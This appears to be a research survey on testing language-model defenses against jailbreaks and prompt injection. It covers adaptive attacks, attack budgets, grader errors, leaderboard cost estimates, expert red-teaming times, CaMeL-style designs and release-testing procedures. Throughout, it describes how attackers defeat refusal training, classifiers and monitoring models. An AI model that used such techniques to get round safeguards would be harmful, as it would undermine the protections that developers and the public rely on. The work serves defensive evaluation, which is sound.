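The other two defenses used adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on adversarial examples that an attack produces. Neither relied on obfuscated gradients, and both held up as their developers had claimed. The stronger one classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training remains robust in tests, although it scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

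Testing with adaptive attacks did not solve the problem. Almost no defense papers included such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they examined. Most were no more robust than an undefended classifier. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to their own. The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques.

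Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses for variety, so their result does not estimate how often defenses fail in general. But they reported on every defense they initially selected, so they did not publish only their successes.

### Old prompts and unadjusted attacks

Language model researchers then repeated the earlier mistakes. Nasr and colleagues describe two common tests: fixed lists of prompts from older papers, and general-purpose attacks such as GCG or TAP run unchanged on a small budget. They consider this testing worse than the practice in image research a decade ago.

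Reusing known attack prompts in a test can mislead because the developers built the defense around prompts like them. RPO's developers, for example, optimized its protective text against existing attacks. A low success rate for similar attacks shows mainly that the optimization worked. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

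Old attack prompts can also fail on a model whose developers have never seen them. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, took 62 sequences of attack texts that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and replayed each three times on all three models. The sequences worked in 67% of replays on the model they had originally succeeded against and in 12% on the other two. Success on another model depended heavily on the direction of transfer. Sequences from GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while those from Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

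General-purpose attacks write new text for each target, so they avoid the problem of stale text. They still miss weaknesses that only someone who understands the defense would look for, as Zhan and colleagues showed by tailoring GCG to a perplexity filter.

### When the search fails

A failed attack looks the same whether the defense is strong or the search for attacks is bad. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found a way to tell the two apart in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They first ran two leading text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna. Even when the attacks could change 30 tokens, they made the model produce a chosen toxic phrase at most 8% of the time, which seemed to show that its safety training worked.

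The researchers then built test cases with known solutions. They put huge numbers of short strings in front of ordinary passages and recorded words that GPT-2, an older model, produced next only about once in a million tries. They used these words as targets, so each target had at least one string known to produce it. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to change, both attacks still failed on most cases.

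Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept pictures, including Mini GPT-4, which uses Vicuna to write its answers. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so they could follow the gradient as they had with image classifiers, and they succeeded every time. They predicted that better text attacks would also break the models that had resisted so far, and GCG appeared the following month.

A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. For images, researchers had a reliable optimizer that needed little compute and beat human attackers, so a failed search was fairly good evidence once they had checked for obfuscated gradients. No equivalent exists for text, because an attacker must replace whole tokens and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to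 Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) adds that image researchers agreed on a limit, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and could see at once whether the classifier was wrong. A jailbreak can be any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful.

AI agents may be narrowing this gap. *Claudini* (2026) had agents write and test new white-box attack algorithms. The best reached an 80% success rate on weapons-related requests against a safeguard model from OpenAI, compared with at most 50% for more than 30 existing methods. Some algorithms the agents developed on unrelated models also worked against MetaSecAlign. These results weaken Tramèr and colleagues' argument that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The algorithms need the model's weights, which the developer of a commercial service has but an outside attacker does not.

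Even a good search needs feedback on how close each failed attempt came to succeeding. Nasr and colleagues note that an attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded is close to guessing at random, so their own search used graded scores. The UK AI Security Institute succeeded with only yes-or-no answers when it attacked Anthropic's classifiers, but it needed 660,000 queries.

An attacker's progress can also be sudden. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, the attacker's scores stayed low at first because the defense stopped every simple attempt. Then it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited the details of the defense. A tester who had stopped while scores were still low would have seen no sign that the attack would succeed.

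Athalye and colleagues listed several signs of a failing search, two of which carry over to language models. In the first, a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information. Hofer and colleagues saw this when TAP beat GCG on Qwen3 4B. In the second, an attack with no limits on its changes still fails. Schwinn and Geisler used similar reasoning when they doubted the first input embedding results for circuit breakers.

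### The same attacks after one round and after fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* gives unusually direct evidence on attack budgets. Jain, Hartmann and Li set up 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another that is doing a job. In one, the defending model reviews conference papers, and the attacker writes an author's reply meant to get a rejected paper accepted. Software checks the defending model's output for the forbidden decision or secret.

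Each of the three models attacked all three, including itself, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 runs. An attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw the defender's reply and the result of the check after each one. The researchers then rescored the same runs as if each had ended earlier, so the rows of the table differ only in the cutoff.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
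|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

(The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, gives 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds.) The success rate was still rising at the cutoff.

Repetition alone could explain much of this increase. Zero successes in 315 runs are compatible with a 1% chance per attempt, and 15 independent attempts at 1% would succeed 14% of the time. The researchers therefore ran a separate test on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while attackers that could see neither made as many attempts and never succeeded. Learning from failure mattered in this test, although 11 of the 13 successes came from one attacking model, Claude Opus 4.6.

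The choice of attacker also had a large effect in the main experiment. Against Claude Opus 4.6, Opus itself succeeded as the attacker in 14.3% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 2.9%. Part of such a gap may come from attacking models refusing to write some attacks.

The rise from one round to 15 is probably steeper than it would be for randomly chosen tasks, because the researchers revised the scenarios during development partly so that successes could emerge over several rounds. Attackers in the first round also had 14 more attempts left, and an attacker with only one attempt might have used it differently.

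### Conversations

The defender started fresh in each of the 15 rounds, so they did not form a conversation. Most people use chatbots over many messages, yet automated tests often send only one. Li and colleagues' human attackers nearly always used more than one message when they broke circuit breakers and similar defenses.

A longer conversation doesn't always help the attacker. In another experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, Jain, Hartmann and Li let the defenders remember earlier rounds. The attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%, and to 15% when the attacker's instructions also took the defender's memory into account. A defender that can see earlier attempts may recognize the next one. Real attackers can either continue a conversation or start a new one, so a test that covers only one option can miss the easier attack.

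### Errors of automated graders

Some successful attacks go uncounted in tests because the safety judge rates the harmful answers as safe. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing only the style of harmful answers could raise the share a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When given text designed to fool them, some judges rated every harmful answer as safe.

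A defense can also miss the same harmful answers as the judge that grades it. Rando and colleagues give the extreme case of a defense that runs the judge itself and blocks every answer the judge labels harmful. This defense would get a perfect score no matter how many harmful answers the judge missed.

Errors in the other direction grow with the attack budget. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at a goal has a 63% chance of at least one false success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human reviewers labeled 6,642 replies that four open models had given under five kinds of attack. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. (Hughes and colleagues had avoided most of this problem in their own study of Best-of-N by reading every reply that the judge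 flagged.)

The title refers to four other judges, which agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than chance. That finding applies to difficult cases, because the reviewers labeled only replies that a first judge had called harmful. This selection left out the plain refusals that judges usually get right, and it also means the study can't show how many real successes the first judge missed.

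False alarms can also give false assurance, because a search that stops at the first flagged reply, as Best-of-N did, may end before it finds a real weakness.

Fixed software rules make mistakes too. The main check in *Adaptive Adversaries* ignored some secrets that appeared inside refusals. One filter treated part of a protected email address as refusal wording, so it missed real leaks of that address. A broader check raised the number of successful attacks from 108 to 152. It also reversed the order of two models, with attack success rates of 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.8% for GPT-5.4. However, some of the added cases only repeated text that the attacker had supplied.

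### Who looks for the weakness

Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defense, while its developers have to show that no attack works. Developers can stop looking for attacks at any time, and every weakness they find makes their own paper harder to publish. Nobody seems to have measured how much this incentive affects their tests.

Selective publication could create false assurance even if every developer were honest. Suppose that researchers think of 100 defenses, 90 of which have a serious weakness, and that each team's own tests find the weakness four times out of five. The teams abandon the 72 defenses they break and publish the other 28. Of those, 18 (64%) have a serious weakness.

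The record doesn't suggest that developers usually hide problems. When Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of the thirteen image defenses, all but one team replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. But the timing of such admissions can matter, and two of MetaSecAlign's developers reported its near-total failure against PISmith in the paper that proposed its replacement. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defense by hand, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses, and make it easy for others to try.

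### What small tests can support

Small fixed tests take few resources to run and use the same attacks every time, so developers can reasonably use them to compare versions and catch updates that bring back an old weakness. A successful attack in such a test is also good evidence of a weakness, provided that someone has checked the model's reply.

A regression test needs to replay each attack more than once. The replays in *Adaptive Adversaries* failed about a third of the time even on the model the attacks came from. A developer who replays such an attack once after an update could easily mistake a chance failure for a fix. If the developer runs three independent replays, an attack that still works 67% of the time would fail all three only about 4% of the time.

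Comparing two versions of a defense can also be sound if both face the same attacks and the test is large enough. Jain, Hartmann and Li added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions telling them to distrust later additions that contradicted the main text. Over 270 runs with each version, the attacker's success rate fell from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios where the attacker invented an authority, successful attacks fell from 23 of 90 runs to none. In another, where the attacker tried to extract a secret from an earlier user's session, they stayed at 18 of 45. These results support the claim that the paragraph stops many fake-authority attacks by this attacker, but not that it solves the problem.

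Smaller differences take more runs to detect than many tests include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success rate from 10% to 5%, a developer needs about 435 independent attempts on each version. If two models both score zero, as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did after one round, the test can't rank them.

Which model resists attacks better also depends on the task. In a larger follow-up, attackers extracted the earlier user's secret from Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 runs and from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. In the scenario with the rejected conference paper, they never succeeded against Opus but succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 runs. A developer who tested only one of these scenarios would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

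A fixed test also becomes less informative as developers use it to improve a defense, because each change fits the defense more closely to those particular attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries* describes a competition that gave participants ten scenarios for development and kept the 21 scored ones separate. Developers can likewise reserve part of their own collection of attacks for scoring.

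## Which defenses have held as attack budgets rose?

By 2026, some commercial models withstood attacks that broke others on small budgets, and specialists needed hours to break the kind of safeguards they had once broken in minutes. Results like these show that a defense has held against the methods and budgets tried so far. Showing that it is robust also requires a reason to think that untried attacks would fail, and few defenses come with one.

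### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI launched its leaderboard in July 2026 to compare models under the same attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them in a general form because companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate in public. Software then combined the techniques into complete attacks. Of more than 100 million possible combinations, the researchers tested 1,000 random ones and 500 that one experienced red teamer had picked.

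The attacks pursued 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains. Half of the goals were technical requests that had little legitimate use and that outside specialists had reviewed. The other half stated their harmful purpose more openly. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight goals per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on 24 new goals, and if it succeeded on at least half again, they tried it on the full set.

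| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-picked attacks | Average spending per universal jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding a first one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | above $14,200 in every domain |
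| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | above $14,200 in every domain |

Both cost columns refer to the random attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the researchers had tested two weeks earlier, also had no universal jailbreaks.

In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak even for the weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the expert found none for Grok. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, wrongly implies that Grok had one, describing a $58 attack on the model that worked in every domain.

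Expertise made a large difference where the safeguards were weak. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%.

### Pricing an attack that nobody found

The $58 and $278 are simply the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This average counts minor variants of one idea as separate successes, and an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a first success would cost:

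expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried per success.

A candidate is one combined attack. The imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight goals and drops it if fewer than four attempts work. Each remaining candidate gets 103 attempts in all, enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one fairly reliably. The researchers then raise the estimate if the successful candidates resemble each other, because ten variants of one weakness are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated weaknesses.

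The choice of measure can change which domain looks weakest. Grok's weakest domain by average spending was cybersecurity, at $24 per jailbreak. But among the four domains in which Grok broke, a first success cost the least in chemistry, at $102, and the most in cybersecurity, at $206.

When no candidate succeeds, the estimated number of candidates per success is infinite, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, the true share of universal jailbreaks could still be as high as one in 333, so they estimate the cost of searching about 333 candidates.

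They conclude, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That is too strong, because $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost of this kind of search. If each candidate had a one in 333 chance of working, an attacker would succeed within 333 candidates 63% of the time, and sometimes within the first ten, at a much lower cost.

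The published limit is also only a rough figure. It is the same for all four models, even though the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. It stays the same for an attacker who skips the cheap eight-goal trial, although skipping it should make the search more expensive. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it did not change under any setting tested.

The automated judge's errors made the 75% threshold harder to reach than it looks. In a check of 600 replies against human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. With those error rates, an attack would need to succeed on about 98% of goals to score 75%, so one that worked on 80% of a domain's goals could have scored below the threshold. The rates may be different for the strongest models, because the checked replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no real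 jailbreaks.

### What the leaderboard left out

None of the 1,500 attacks adapted to the model's replies, though some added a scripted follow-up message. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive searches such as GCG and the UK AI Security Institute's boundary point attack because running them on every goal would have cost too much, although they note that such attacks can work best against the most robust models. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it calculated its prices for an attacker who already has its software.

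FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately easier than the hardest possible test.

The omission probably matters a great deal for Claude Fable 5. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested both models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both resisted most attacks, and static methods of disguising a request almost always failed. Most of the attacks that succeeded revised their prompts. The leaderboard's zero for Fable 5 therefore comes mainly from static attacks, which this model resists best.

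### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed leading systems, released six months apart, in tests of biological misuse. The specialists needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older system and just over seven hours to jailbreak the newer one, about 40 times as long.

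The attackers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the seven hours included inventing a new one. Part of the increase may therefore reflect only the blocking of known attacks. But the attackers had also improved. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, says his team has answered each advance in defense with more sophisticated attacks. With the skills it had six months earlier, the team might have needed more than seven hours. Davies calls time a rough measure and says the institute is working on better ones.

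Two systems are also too few to establish a general trend, and the institute's other results vary widely. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours.

More capable models were not much harder to break. In AISI's contest with Gray Swan, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. AISI attributes the improvements mainly to the effort companies put into their safeguards. It adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that the model monitoring it cannot.

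By the end of 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

In 2026, the institute's specialists took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The 2025 jailbreak took slightly longer, at seven hours, but that doesn't mean safeguards got weaker, because the earlier test was about biology. Misuse is harder to block in cybersecurity because so much legitimate work resembles an attack.

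OpenAI spent far more on testing the next model, GPT-5.6. The model's system card reports over 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to a summary of the card by the security company Penligent. OpenAI fixed the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

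FAR.AI tested both models after their release and found no universal jailbreak for either. Specialists had recently broken both models in a matter of hours, but OpenAI changed the safeguards before FAR.AI's tests, so the two sets of results are consistent. A developer who saw only the leaderboard's results would not have known about the earlier breaks.

Claude Fable 5 is a partial exception to the institute's record of breaking every system it tests. Institute staff reported finding no universal jailbreak in a short test before the model's release, but Amazon researchers found their narrower bypass within days of the release.

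OpenAI reports a further improvement in GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the leaderboard's tests. *Path to Astra* says that the model refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured this on its own set of attacks, and the improvement seems to come mostly from new refusal training. The result doesn't show how many hours a specialist would need to break the whole system.

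### A layered defense for open models

Smaller developers who run open models can't copy all of this, but they can add layers that need few resources. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) describes one such design. It marks the user's message as data, as Spotlighting does, and adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. The model then rereads its answer without the conversation and replaces it with a refusal if it looks harmful.

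The researchers tested the defense on 300 HarmBench requests, first with one fixed prompt each and then with an attacker that had ten attempts. The attacker was Mistral 7B, a small model that read each reply and revised its prompt.

| Defense | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed prompt | Qwen2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
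| Reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Ten attempts by a weak attacker were enough to undo most of the apparent protection on Qwen. An attack on one request took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Bayoumi and colleagues treat these success rates as lower bounds, since a determined attacker would not stop at ten. (Some of the successes may be false, though, because one automated classifier judged them all and the paper reports no human check.)

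The defense still cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Llama by about three quarters, although its advantage over the reminder alone could be due to chance. It also made both models refuse more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with refusals rising from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

Most of the rise on Qwen came from repeated attempts. On a sample of 100 requests, the attacker defeated the layered defense on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. In the experiment by Jain, Hartmann and Li, by contrast, attackers who could not see their earlier attempts never succeeded. The results probably differ because the defenses on Qwen were weak enough for a fresh prompt to work fairly often, so the attacker had less need to learn from earlier attempts.

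An earlier version of the defense used a classifier to choose which requests needed protection, so that ordinary users would not be affected. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ reduce this risk with an oversensitive first stage.

### Limiting what an attack can achieve

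Refusal training and classifiers have to respond correctly to each attack, so they may always be vulnerable to new wordings. Some defenses against prompt injection instead assume that the model will sometimes follow hidden instructions, and they restrict what it can do when that happens. CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is the best-known example.

CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The program might find the notes from a meeting, extract a colleague's address and send that person a file. The other model reads the untrusted notes and returns the address, but it has no tools and can't change the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted text and checks each action against a set of rules.

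If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, the attack fails because the program has no step that deletes anything and nothing in the notes can add one. This is true whether the attacker has tried 10 wordings or 10 million. An unsuccessful attack can't provide this kind of evidence, because the argument covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as the software works as intended.

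The guarantee covers only some kinds of harm. The notes could contain a false address, and the second model could return it. The user's file would then go to the attacker unless a rule forbids sending it to an address from an untrusted source. Someone has to write such rules for every tool, and strict ones will block some legitimate work or trigger so many approval requests that users stop reading them. Hidden text can also make the agent give the user a false summary, which requires no forbidden action.

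Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the next email requests, the agent can't write its whole program before reading the email.

CaMeL also doesn't protect against jailbreaks, because it treats the user as trusted, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The harm is usually in the text of the answer, so there may be no separate action to block. The closest equivalent for jailbreaks is filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that the model never learns it. But filtering gives no comparable guarantee, because an attacker who has the removed documents can put them in the prompt.

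## How large should the attack budget be before release?

Refusal training and classifiers offer no guarantee like CaMeL's, so a developer who relies on them has to decide how much to attack them before release. Researchers have given two main answers.

Nasr and colleagues argue that a test should not cap the attacker's computation, so that a good result reflects the strength of the defense rather than the attacker's limits. They follow the computer security convention of assuming that attackers know how the system works and have plenty of computing power. They accept defenses that, like encryption, would take more computation to break than current technology can supply, but not defenses that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours.

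Ehghaghi and colleagues write that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than aim for perfect robustness. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build a test around one kind of attacker, a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A safeguard that adds several weeks to such a person's work may be enough to make them give up.

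The two answers apply to different claims. If a developer claims that a defense stops attackers in general, one successful attack refutes the claim, whatever it cost. If the developer claims that a novice with $30,000 would fail, an attack that cost $300,000 to develop does not refute it. Nasr and colleagues tested general claims and state that they did not study how hard each defense was to break.

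The queries for the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $330, but the institute's staff spent months developing the method. The safeguards failed under an uncapped standard but held under the capped one, because a novice working alone could not have developed the attack. That novice could still afford to run it if someone else published or sold the code, at least until the company closed the account. A cap based on how hard an attack is to discover therefore works only while attackers don't share what they find. Clymer and colleagues have the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

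Every test has a cap in practice, including the one by Nasr and colleagues. A developer can limit testers to the money, hours and queries a particular attacker would have, and still follow the rest of their advice by telling testers how the defense is designed and letting them choose any method.

### From testing hours to risk

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of risk. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm. Red teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours each person spent. If the live system would have banned an account, the red teamer keeps working, and the developer adds the time it would take to replace the account. A separate team measures that time.

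The developer also has to estimate how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. In its simplest form, the calculation is

expected successes per year = A × Σ w(t) × s(t), summed over t,

where A is the number of attempts per year, w(t) is the share of attackers who would give up after time t, and s(t) is the chance of success by then. If evading the safeguards takes time d, the attacker has only t − d left for the project, so s(t − d) replaces s(t).

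The numbers in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that evading the safeguards takes one month and that people who would give up sooner do no better than they would without the AI assistant.

| Time before giving up | People per year | Successes without the assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 900 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
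| Three months | 90 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| One year | 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.56 | 2.30 | 1.09 |

The unprotected assistant adds 1.74 expected successes per year and the protected one adds 0.53, so the safeguards remove about 70% of the added risk. Among the ten people who would persist for a year, the safeguards remove only 13% of the added risk. Delay works best against people who were likely to give up anyway. Specialists once needed seven hours to jailbreak a leading system for biological misuse, which would hardly matter to someone with their skills and a year to spend.

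The least reliable inputs are the number of attackers and their persistence. Clymer and colleagues would estimate these partly by surveying experts, and there are few real cases to check the estimates against. Even so, a developer who does the calculation has to state how long the safeguards must delay attackers, and which attackers they must delay.

### Measuring the budget in computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the attacker's effort in arithmetic operations. For each query limit, they plot the share of goals achieved against the average computation used per goal, including computation by any attacking model and the judge. They summarize this "risk-compute curve" by the computation needed to achieve half of the goals and the average gain in success per unit of computation.

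The table gives the first of those measures, in trillions of operations, for two pairs of small open models, with at most ten steps per goal. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189 | 45 | 25 |

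Moving to the larger Qwen2.5 model multiplied the required attack budget by 20 for GCG but by only 2.8 for the templates. An attacker who can choose would use the templates, so 2.8 is the better estimate of the gain in robustness. A developer who tested only with GCG would have greatly overestimated that gain.

The extra safety training slightly increased the budget that PAIR and the templates needed, but it made GCG much more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the GCG result to the training examples, which were ordinary sentences and did not resemble GCG's output. With PAIR, SafeRL was easier to break than the original model at low budgets and harder at high ones, so a test at a single budget could have ranked either model as more robust. The budget needed to break SafeRL with templates differed about fivefold between kinds of harm, and was largest for harassment and smallest for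 cybercrime.

These measures are better for comparing models than for deciding whether an attack takes enough effort to deter attackers. GCG, the slowest attack, took only one to three minutes of processor time per goal in these experiments, too little to deter anyone. The operation count also leaves out human work, and none of the three attacks targeted a particular defense.

### A procedure for release testing

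A developer should first write down its safety claim, including what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the claim assumes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes this the first step. The claim has to be more specific than "the model is robust to jailbreaks" for testers to check it. For example, they could test the claim that a person with $30,000, ordinary customer access and three months would not get detailed answers to most of a fixed list of questions.

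The claim also has to define success. When Zhang and colleagues attacked SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, they achieved 67 of 100 goals by their ordinary standard, but only 24 when an answer had to contain specifics someone could act on. Definitions can also change between releases. Before launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that an outside bounty had found no universal jailbreak. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, and allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Readers can't tell from these two statements whether the safeguards became stronger.

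A model may need a separate robustness claim for each setting in which it is used. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

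**Testers should have at least the attacker's access and knowledge.** Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human red teamers about every defense in the system, since attackers may work out what the defenses are or read about them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests also giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser blocking thresholds, because a criminal might put in much more effort than a red team can. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that they don't share blind spots.

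Developers can get more information from a short test by loosening the classifier's threshold. If attackers can't break a classifier that lets through more than the released version will, that is strong evidence that the stricter released version is robust. If they do break it, the developer has to run the same attacks at the release threshold before drawing any conclusion.

**Developers should combine automated search with human experts.** People found weaknesses that automated attacks missed in the AgentDojo contest and in the tests of circuit breakers. Experts can use automated search to decide where to start. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues found that random and expert-guided attacks did best in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and domain. The expert mostly made fuller use of weaknesses that the random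 search had already exposed. A developer could therefore run the automated search in every domain and send specialists first to those where it did best. If the search finds nothing, it can't help rank the domains, so specialists should test every domain the claim covers.

**A curve of attack success against budget is more informative than a single rate.** The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. If every scenario had been equally hard, 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some scenarios were much harder than others. A reader who saw only the 4.7% would not have known that the rate was still rising steeply between 10 and 100 attempts.

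Such a curve is most useful when each release is tested at the same numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. This is a clear improvement, but the 15-attempt results can't be placed on the older curve, which has points at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The article also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to the same attacker.

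An attack success curve should also be labeled with the attack used. In a coding environment, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them, according to VentureBeat. The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 had been zero over 200 attempts in a coding environment. The numbers alone don't show whether the newer model was weaker or the attack was stronger.

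The most detailed proposal for common reporting comes from the research organization GovAI and covers biological misuse. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations:

1. Report performance on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, including how often the safeguards block harmless prompts.
2. Report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
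3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model, because customers on different platforms may get different protection.
4. Specify how the safeguards must strengthen as the model becomes more helpful for biological work.
5. Report how new findings lead to reassessment and updates.
6. Give vetted researchers access to capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block.
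7. Add other oversight wherever that access relaxes the model's restrictions.

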